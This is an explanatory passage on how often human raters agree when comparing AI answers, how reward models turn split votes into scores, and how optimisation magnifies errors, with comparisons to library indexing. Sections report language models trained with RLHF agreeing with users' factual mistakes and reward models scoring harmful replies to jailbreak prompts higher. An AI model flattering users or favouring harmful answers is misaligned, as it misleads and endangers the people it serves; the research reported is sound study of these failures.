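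## How often do people agree about AI answers, and why do they differ?

Raters who compare two AI answers typically agree on the better one 60% to 80% of the time. Professional indexers seldom agree that often, but raters are far more likely to agree by chance because they have only two options. Some developers publish rates of agreement among raters, while others publish rates of agreement between raters and the researchers who hired them.

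### Agreement in the early feedback experiments

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers set the standard by their own judgment and trained raters to match it, using detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for discussing hard cases. Yet in one set of comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, but the standard errors are 4 and 2 percentage points respectively, so the difference may be due to chance.

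Close comparisons were harder. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when the same trained model had written both summaries, and about 80% when a person had written one and an earlier model had written the other. Agreement reached about 95% in cases the researchers had discussed. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also persuade one person to give way, so the 95% doesn't show how much of the original disagreement was error. All these figures exclude pairs on which either person had no preference, and this probably makes the figures higher.

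Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 raters for a much wider range of tasks, from brainstorming to answering questions. These raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the project's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screened raters won't necessarily agree more often, because the test selected people who could spot harmful answers and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

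Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported the lowest of the well-known early figures in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. On about 320 comparisons, raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time. Written instructions may explain part of the gap between this figure and the 77% for summaries, but two summaries of one post are also easier to compare than two replies in an open conversation. The raters had also written the questions themselves, so the researchers were judging replies to somebody else.

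The type of task affects agreement even when a project recruits all its raters the same way. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four raters with university degrees judged each pair of answers. Each rater's agreement with the others averaged 67% overall and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 types of task.

### Correcting for chance

The raters in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) agreed with the researchers 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. These rates are much lower, but the raters were picking the best of several options, which makes chance agreement rarer. With four options, for example, people who choose at random agree 25% of the time.

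Chance-corrected measures allow for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, describes the most common one for two people, Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If raters choose between two options and pick each equally often, chance agreement is 50%. If they agree 73% of the time, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.46, which means they achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The table applies the same calculation to the early figures.

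| Who was compared | Observed agreement | Kappa, if both options are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with researchers, summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 77% | 0.54 |
| Researchers with one another, summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 73% | 0.46 |
| Screened raters with one another (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Unscreened raters with one another (Ouyang and colleagues) | 77.3% | 0.55 |
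| Raters with researchers, conversations (Bai and colleagues) | 63% | 0.26 |

Chance agreement rises when one option is more common. If raters accept 65% of answers and reject the rest, chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%. Observed agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of only 0.41.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support human agency, reports a related measure, alpha, that also corrects for chance agreement. A total of 468 raters assessed 900 answers, with about five raters per answer. Alpha averaged 0.32 between one rater and the mean of the others, and was 0.58 between a language model used as a judge and the mean of the raters. When the researchers examined disagreements between the model and the raters, they tended to side with the model and suspected that the raters had lacked knowledge or time, so some of the low agreement may be noise.

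None of these figures is comparable to the percentages for indexers. Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs and agree on 73. If we list the answers each rater preferred, the two lists share 73 answers and contain 127 distinct answers in total. Hooper's measure gives 73/127, or 57%, close to the 55% for MEDLINE indexers. But raters who tossed coins would score about 33% on this measure, while indexers who picked terms at random would score almost zero.

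Kappa doesn't solve the problem either. The lists of 8 and 10 terms that share 6 score 50% on Hooper's measure. If the vocabulary has 10,000 terms, the two indexers made the same decision, to use a term or leave it out, on 9,994 of them. Their observed agreement is 99.94% and their kappa is 0.67, the same as their score on Rolling's measure. The baseline for that kappa is people who pick terms blindly from the whole vocabulary, and even an indexer who had read only the title would not do that. The baseline for a rater's kappa of 0.46 is a coin toss between two answers that may be almost equally good.

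### One agreement rate, different situations

Agreement of 73% can arise in different ways. In one hypothetical project, raters split 84 to 16 on every pair of answers, so two raters chosen at random agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%. In another, raters are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Two random raters then agree on all of the unanimous pairs and, on average, half of the others, which is also 73%.

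In the first project, every pair has a majority preference that more labels would reveal, while in the second, more than half the pairs have none. A developer who collects two labels per pair can't tell the projects apart, because the labels match 73% of the time in both. With four labels per pair, the developer can see the difference.

| How four raters divide | Every pair splits 84 to 16 | 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split |
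|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 50% | 53% |
| Three against one | 39% | 27% |
| Two against two | 11% | 20% |

Developers don't always have the labels for this check. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons.

Even a split of 84 to 16 may come from either lasting differences between people or each person's own inconsistency, as with indexers and borderline topics. Researchers have to ask the same people again to find out which.

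### What raters disagree about

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of disagreement in language data, sorts the causes of disagreement into three groups: the material, the design of the task and the people doing it. It adds that these causes can interact, as when people of different backgrounds read an ambiguous sentence differently.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such causes in two large sets of preference labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the scores to work out preferences for about 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly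 preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Agreement was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. Measuring agreement on the original release would have overstated it.

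The researchers then examined diverging pairs to see what might have divided the raters. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the diverging pairs they classified from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. When one person asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32% of pairs, and an unclear request in 20% and 22%. For example, when one user told the model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other imitated its command line. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%.

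Some of these causes resemble those found among indexers. Raters who disagree about length partly disagree about how much an answer should cover, which is close to what indexers call exhaustivity. Raters also disagreed about how technical an explanation should be, a choice similar to an indexer's decision about how specific a term should be.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from raters' mistakes. This is plausible, but their evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Three of the researchers classified 50 pairs from each dataset, so the 38% for length could easily be 25% or 50% in the full set. They also disagreed about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. More importantly, they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a researcher looking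 for a reason will usually find one, even if a rater clicked on the wrong answer by mistake. Length would be a poor explanation if the pairs on which raters agreed differed in length just as much.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives more direct evidence from an experiment that changed the task. Raters who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. This fits the idea that some raters had disagreed about how to weigh the two qualities rather than about the answers themselves. But most of the disagreement remained, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality should count.

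### What PRISM shows about different people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked with 21 language models about subjects of their choice, including some that were controversial in their own communities. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave them no definition of a good reply.

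The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and on the topic of conversation. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the results for the top ten models varied a great deal when the researchers drew random samples of 100 people.

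People also asked about different things, which could make it look as though they had different tastes. To check this, the researchers found small groups of participants who had sent messages with the same meaning. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within these groups, so the choice of subject doesn't account for all the variation.

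In the sample designed to represent the United States, participants preferred the most popular model in only 45% of the conversations where they could choose it. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice among four models, but participants usually preferred one of the others.

PRISM can't provide an agreement rate like those from MultiPref, because participants wrote their own messages and few of them rated the same reply. The participants were English-speaking online workers, and were more White, Western and educated than the world's population. The differences between regions may therefore be smaller or larger among people who don't speak English or don't do paid surveys.

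### Raters who disagree with themselves

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found that people gave answers inconsistent with their own earlier ones about 25% of the time across four language tasks. They also reviewed earlier research and found that studies in the field rarely report self-consistency.

That 25% is close to the 27% of comparisons on which the researchers in the summary experiment disagreed with one another. If raters of AI answers were equally inconsistent in their own choices, this alone could explain almost all of their disagreement, because two people who lean towards the same answer to the same degree agree with each other as often as each agrees with himself. But the two figures come from different tasks, so we can't conclude that this is what happens. Relevance judges agreed with themselves much more often than with one another. To find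 out which pattern holds for preference labels, researchers need to measure both kinds of agreement on the same pairs.

People can be inconsistent even within a few minutes. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited PRISM participants back about two years later, and 530 returned. Each person talked with four models side by side, scored each conversation from 0 to 100, and then ranked the four. The scores and the ranking put the same model first 68.8% of the time. Chance would give about 25%, so most people had some preference, but in almost a third of cases the top model depended on whether they were scoring or ranking. Many of these mismatches probably involved conversations that the person found nearly equal.

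Participants' behaviour matched their stated favourites even less. The model they wrote to first or most was the one they rated or ranked highest only about 30% to 39% of the time. A developer who infers preferences from what users do may therefore get different labels from one who asks them.

The participants' general views seemed more stable. Before the 2023 study, they had described in their own words how an AI should behave, and in 2025, 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. This test is easy to pass, since people may be inclined to agree with their own words when they see them again. Still, a person can consistently want AI to be honest and polite and be unsure which of two honest, polite answers is better.

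Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that some labels express no preference at all. They draw on Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political survey question again months later. People often answer such questions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater who must choose between two greetings may answer for the same reasons.

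Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM and found 683 cases in which one person had rated two very similar exchanges. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of the 44 inconsistent cases in which the message, reply and model were identical, the researchers judged that 57% reflected no real preference. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 32%, the researchers thought people had formed a preference on the spot. One participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

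The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the researchers selected because they were inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most preference labels are meaningless. The reasons are the researchers' interpretation. PRISM participants rated several replies at once, so a score of 50 for a greeting might have meant that it was average among the replies on the screen. A person could give the same reply three different scores and still prefer it to the same alternatives each time.

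Ghafouri and colleagues found similar inconsistency in PluriHarms, where people scored how harmful a request to an AI was. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. More consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent raters would make the requests look more harmful. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random error. But part of the link might come from the scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent even if they read carelessly.

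### When several answers are acceptable

Forcing raters to choose one answer can also produce different labels from people who hold the same view. Suppose both raters of the diabetes answers think either answer is acceptable. If each picks one at random, their labels will differ half the time.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this by asking people to accept or reject each answer separately. Even a simple question about Malaysia may have two reasonable answers. Someone who asks when the country became independent could be told 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts about local issues such as language, religion and work, with three answers and three raters per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at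 least two raters. A developer who kept only the most popular answer to those prompts would discard at least one other that most raters accepted.

The 79% is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they judged. If each judgment had an independent 65% chance of being an acceptance, whatever the answer, about 80% of prompts would still have at least two answers that a majority accepted. Participants could therefore have produced this result without agreeing on which answers were acceptable.

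In 70% of cases, an individual rater accepted more than one answer to the same prompt, a result that doesn't depend on how many others agreed. Participants also gave written reasons. In one case about the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and office habits.

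The study is small, and its prompts were about subjects on which several views were likely. The instructions told participants that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept as many answers as they liked, which may have encouraged them to accept more. The results therefore can't show how often ordinary requests have several acceptable answers, but they show that making people choose one answer can hide others they find acceptable.

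### Where the comparison with indexing is weak

An indexer who thinks two terms are equally useful can often assign both, while a rater in a forced choice has to reject one answer. Indexers can therefore also disagree about how many terms to assign, which has no equivalent in a forced choice. Some feedback projects allow ties, which makes the two tasks slightly more similar.

Indexers usually also work under a written policy. Instructions in feedback projects vary much more. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but told raters there were no firm rules for trading them off. Bai and colleagues relied mainly on raters' intuitions. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same rater could therefore prefer one answer during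 training and the other during evaluation and be right both times, just as a term can be correct under one indexing policy and wrong under another.

Raters often know less than indexers about the people they serve. An indexer at an agricultural library has some idea of who uses it, but the raters hired by Ouyang and colleagues had to infer what a stranger wanted from the message alone. The researchers acknowledged that the raters might misread it. This problem is smaller when raters write their own messages, as they did for PRISM, though people paid to think of a question may care less about the answer than someone who needs it.

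Raters may also have less practice than professional indexers. About 1,000 people labelled HelpSteer2, and according to Zhang and colleagues, each labelled an average of about 75 examples. An indexer may handle thousands of documents under the same rules, so some disagreement among raters could come from inexperience, which would be rare among indexers.

Finally, a library has to index whatever documents it acquires, while a developer can choose which answers to compare. Two answers from the same strong model may be so alike that careful raters disagree about which is better. Such close comparisons will probably become more common as models improve, so agreement could fall even if raters are just as careful.

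## What does a reward model learn when its labels disagree?

A reward model gives each answer one score, even if raters disagree about which answer is better. The usual fitting method bases the gap between two answers' scores on the share of raters who chose each answer, regardless of why the raters disagreed.

### From a split vote to a score

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of research on how AI training combines people's preferences. If r1 and r2 are the scores of two answers to the same question, the model predicts that a rater will prefer answer 1 with probability

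P(answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

This is the logistic function of r1 − r2. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the scores to minimise a loss, which measures how badly they predict the labels. For each label, the loss is

loss = −ln(predicted probability of the rater's choice)

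If the scores imply an 88% chance that the rater will choose answer 1, the loss is 0.13 when the rater chooses it and 2.13 when the rater chooses answer 2.

Now suppose that a share *p* of raters choose answer 1. Write *d* for the gap r1 − r2 and σ(*d*) for the logistic function of *d*. The average loss is

L(*d*) = −*p* ln σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − σ(*d*))

The slope of this function is σ(*d*) − *p*, so the loss is lowest when σ(*d*) = *p*, that is, when the predicted share equals the actual share. Solving for *d* gives the best-fitting gap:

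*d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If 60% of raters prefer the long diabetes answer and 40% the short one, the gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With only two answers to compare, the majority's choice always gets the higher score. *PAFO* (2026), which describes a way to tune reward models for minority groups, starts from the observation that a model trained on everyone's labels tends to learn the majority's preferences.

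### One gap, several causes

A 60 to 40 split can come from raters who are all nearly indifferent, each choosing the long answer 60% of the time. It can also come from two groups with strong and opposite views. Or every rater might prefer the long answer, but a confusing form causes 40% of them to click the wrong one. The fitted gap is 0.405 in all three cases, but the developer should respond differently to each. If raters are nearly indifferent, either answer will do. If they are divided, either answer will disappoint many people. If the form is confusing, the developer should fix it.

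Random errors shrink the fitted reward gap between two answers, and rarer errors shrink it less. The answers stay in the right order as long as the error rate is below half and mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Suppose all raters favour one answer and 10% of labels are flipped by accident. That answer then gets 90% of the labels, and the fitted gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. Without the errors, the labels would be unanimous and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. If raters are truly split 70 to 30, the same error rate changes the observed split to 66 to 34 and reduces the gap from 0.85 to 0.66.

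*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general version of this. The fitted scores rank answers by the average value people give them, provided that the variation around that average is independent and follows the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer.

Real errors may not be so even. Participants in Hosking and colleagues' experiment overlooked more factual errors when an answer was assertive, which would raise the scores of assertive answers in particular. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any large group of raters will change some close verdicts, but the average rating also shifted by about 13 points out of 100, which suggests these raters' errors had not cancelled out.

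### What more labels can show

With 100 labels on one pair of answers, a 60% share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which falls to about half a point with 10,000 labels. The developer then knows the reward gap between the answers to within roughly 0.04, but still doesn't know why the raters split.

Asking the same raters about the same pair again provides some of the missing information. The table assumes they don't remember their first choice.

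| Why raters split 60 to 40 | Fitted gap | Raters who repeat their choice |
|---|---|---|
| All are nearly indifferent | 0.405 | 52% |
| Two groups have fixed, opposite views | 0.405 | 100% |
| All prefer one answer, but 40% of labels are slips | 0.405 | 52% |

Repeating a comparison identifies the fixed groups, but it doesn't show whether the other raters are indifferent or making mistakes. To find out, the developer would have to talk to the raters or change the form. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses an answer 75% of the time may have a weak preference worth training on. But the 75% could also come from the wording of the question or the order of the answers, so a developer who repeats a comparison should vary both.

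Rater identities help in a different way, by linking one person's choices across questions. If the raters who choose the short diabetes answer also choose short answers about visas and tax, they probably prefer brevity. A developer who pools the labels anonymously can't see this pattern. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that separate reward models for different groups of raters fitted each group's preferences better. The study was preliminary and didn't test whether language models trained with those reward models would write better answers.

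How much information each rater must provide depends on how the developer assumes people choose. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the mix of preferences. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter result, that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of rater and that developers need rankings of at least three answers. The proofs use different models of how people choose, so a developer can't simply adopt either number. Halpern and colleagues add that the time a rater takes to decide may also show how strong the preference is.

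### When the majority's favourite gets a lower score

With three or more answers, an answer can get the highest score even if it loses a direct vote against another. Suppose a developer has three answers to the daughter's question about diabetes. A is the full page of information, B is three changes with a reason for each, and C is the three changes alone. Sixty percent of the raters want detail and rank A over B over C. The other 40% want something to act on but like to know the reasons, so they rank B over C over A.

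The table below shows the results if the developer samples every pair equally often and raters always choose the answer they rank higher. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so A's reward is fixed at 0.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

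A beats each of the others by majority vote, but B has the highest average win rate and the highest reward. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters would choose B over A, but only 40% did.

This happens because one set of scores can't match all three results exactly. The scores that minimize the loss match each answer's average win rate instead. They predict that A will beat B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time, which averages 60%, as in the labels. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by average win rate. Voting theorists call this ranking the Borda count.

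B may well be the best choice, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, though critics complain that it also favours bland ones. We can't tell from the labels whether A or B is better here, because two different cases would produce the same rankings. If the 60% like B almost as much as A and the 40% find A useless, B is better on average. If the 60% get little from B and the 40% find all three answers almost equally good, A is better.

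The result also depends on which other answers the developer includes. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40 and get the higher reward. If C stayed but the developer added three paraphrases of A that raters like exactly as much as the original, A's average win rate would be 54% and B's 52%, so A would come first even though no rater had changed their mind. Language models produce many near copies of an answer, so this could happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to define "close". Iivonen faced a similar decision about which index terms to count as one concept.

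Some developers collect several labels for each pair and train only on the majority's choice. A then comes first because it wins both of its contests. But a 60 to 40 split now looks unanimous, so the labels no longer keep the gap at 0.405. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that programs trained on majority labels to classify social media posts as hateful or offensive were too confident about posts on which people had disagreed. The study used one dataset and one type of model, and its suggestion that reward models behave the same way is only a hypothesis.

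Raters could also exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A falsely ranked C above B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have a reason to do this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that raters don't benefit from lying under other assumptions. One is that the trained model gives each answer as often as its score predicts people would choose it, instead of always giving the highest-scoring one. In either case, a rater would need to know a good deal about the other raters to cheat successfully.

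All of this assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model calculates scores from features that many answers share, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for a simple class of reward models, the best fit can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better. The proof constructs such a case but doesn't show how common it is.

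### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which criterion the rater applied, or a passing mood. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise US school students on college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give lower scores to answers that mention the grant, though some students depend on the information.

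Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 point of value when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant then gives students an average gain of 1.2 points. But 80% of labels favour the answer that leaves it out, so that answer's score is 1.39 higher. The labels record which answer each student chose but not how much it mattered to them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is a limit of the labels as well as the Bradley-Terry model. No method that uses only comparisons, however many, can always rank answers by their average value. They also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, because a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

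Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. One version estimates an average and a spread, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. For a single pair of answers, the same problem remains, because many pairs of distributions fit a 60 to 40 split. The method can work when the model learns from comparisons with many other answers, because a wide spread better fits an answer that sometimes loses even to much weaker ones.

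The researchers tested the method on comparisons published by Bai and colleagues. Raters had labelled half of them for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the reward models were trained without information about which criterion each label reflected. The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

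| Labels used in training | How answers were scored | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | One score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | One score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | List of scores, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | List of scores, near the bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

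The reward model trained on the mixed labels preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time, far more often than the model trained only on harmlessness. The method also detected the mixture. In the version with an average and a spread, the answers explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

The reduction in jailbreaks came from scoring each answer near the bottom of its range, at the lowest 1%, rather than from the range itself. This penalised answers of uncertain value, which was sensible for harmful requests, and accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 percentage points lower than the standard model's. But this scoring would also penalise an answer that most people find excellent and a few dislike. The experiments tested only the reward models' scores, not a chatbot trained with them.

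### How much value can a single score lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how badly training on comparisons can serve people on average. They define distortion as the highest average value a model could provide if its developer knew exactly what everyone wanted, divided by the average value the trained model provides. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means people get, on average, half the value they could have had. Each method's distortion is its highest ratio over all possible populations.

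In their model, each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1. The more two answers differ in value, the more likely the person is to choose the one they value more. A number β measures how reliably people make that choice. When β is 5, a person chooses the answer they value more 99% of the time if the values differ by 1, and 62% of the time if they differ by 0.1.

Suppose β is 5, and 20% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. The other 80% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. Almost everyone in the first group chooses A, and so do 38% of the second group, because they only slightly prefer B. Overall, almost exactly 50% of people choose A, so the fitted reward gap is about zero. Yet A is worth 0.20 to the average person and B only 0.08. If there were many answers like B and only one like A, a developer with one comparison per person couldn't identify A except by luck.

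Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 2.5 when β is 5. If the developer lets the language model change freely, the worst case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is higher, but at most the square of this figure, about 6.4.

Developers usually limit how far training can move the language model from its original behaviour, and this can make the worst-case loss much larger. Suppose raters mostly compare A and B with a third answer, C, that the language model almost never gives. The scores of A and B then mainly reflect how each did against C. But the language model has to choose between A and B, and the one with the higher score may be far worse for the average person. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, the loss grows exponentially with β.

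These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then tested a method that learns directly from pairwise contests instead of from scores. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, which means that group got about 78% of the value of its own best single option. When the method could give different groups different coffees, the distortion fell to 1.08 and the share rose to about 93%. Preferences about advice or politics may be more divided than preferences about coffee.

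Wojtowicz and colleagues come closer to the real task. They fitted a simple model of preferences to each of 2,387 people who had compared AI answers, then calculated how well a model trained on everyone's pooled labels would serve each person. The results varied widely, and some people would have been better off with a random choice between the answers. A model that maximised average welfare also left some people worse off than random choice, so some of the harm comes from giving everyone the same model and not from the way RLHF combines labels. The researchers described each answer with only 15 features and didn't train a language model, so their figures are a rough guide.

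All these averages assume that one person's value of 0.5 means the same as another's, which nobody can check from the labels.

### Why training can magnify a small error

If a reward model scores some kind of answer too highly, training teaches the language model to produce more answers of that kind. A mistaken index term affects people who search for it, but it doesn't lead to more documents that fit the mistake.

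In the standard mathematical description of this training, the odds that the language model gives one answer instead of another change according to

new odds = original odds × e^(*s* × gap)

where *s* is the strength of the optimisation. The table shows how often a model would give the higher-scoring of two answers if it originally gave each half the time.

| Strength of optimisation | Raters split 60 to 40 | Raters split 52 to 48 |
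|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 88% | 60% |
| 10 | 98% | 69% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 98% |

At a strength of 1, the language model reproduces the raters' split. At higher strengths, the minority's choice almost disappears, even if the split is so close that hiring different raters might have reversed it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a similar case, in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications. A model trained on the average will favour directness and serve the 40% badly.

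Selection also favours answers whose scores are too high. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and scoring error both vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen answer's score overstates its quality by about 1.8 on average, even though the scores of all 100 answers are right on average. Selection still helps, because the chosen answer is also about 1.8 better than a typical one. Selection helps less when the errors follow a pattern, such as a bonus for flattery, because a language model can learn the pattern.

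In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested this with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

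A language model then wrote several answers to each question, and the one the reward model scored highest was kept. Choosing from more answers made the result more likely to endorse the user's mistake where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction. A model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it. Optimisation can therefore strengthen either good or bad judgments, depending on which the reward model has learnt.

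The researchers tested finished reward models, not the labels behind them, so this experiment doesn't show whether the bias came from raters who disagreed or from raters who shared a preference for agreement. A 2026 study by Ali and colleagues provides more direct evidence about disagreement. According to Chua and colleagues, it shows that a trained model's behaviour can change with the mix of raters, how the developer handles their disagreements, the rating scale and the optimisation method.

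## Should raters be made to agree, or should their differences be kept?

Developers can change a rating task until raters agree, or they can keep each rater's answer and decide later how to use it. Libraries have tried both. They write rules that lead indexers to the same term, and some also store many terms for one document so that people who use different words can all find it.

### What raised agreement among indexers

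*Effect of indexing aids on the reliability of indexers* (Slamecka and Jacoby, 1963) reports an experiment on indexing patents. Prescriptive aids, which specify which term to use, raised agreement, but a thesaurus that only suggested terms did not. This is probably because suggestions add choices. An indexer who looks up *child nutrition* and finds five related terms has six to choose from, and a colleague may choose a different one.

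Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva's comparison of vocabularies weakly supports the same conclusion. Besides the nine professionals, 54 students indexed the same three abstracts. Agreement averaged 34.2% among students given the plain list of terms, 31.9% among those given a thesaurus that defined every term, and 26.5% among those given the standard thesaurus. Agreement was highest with the plain list in both groups, but the thesaurus with definitions came second among students and last among professionals. Hudon's 1998 experiments, which they summarise, also found that definitions did not make novices more consistent overall. For the main term alone, novices with definitions agreed more than novices without them on 7 of 12 documents, but 12 coin tosses would give at least 7 heads 39% of the time.

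Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva measured only agreement, and "reliability" in Slamecka and Jacoby's title also means agreement, so none of this shows that the more consistent lists were more useful.

### Settling disagreements or recording them

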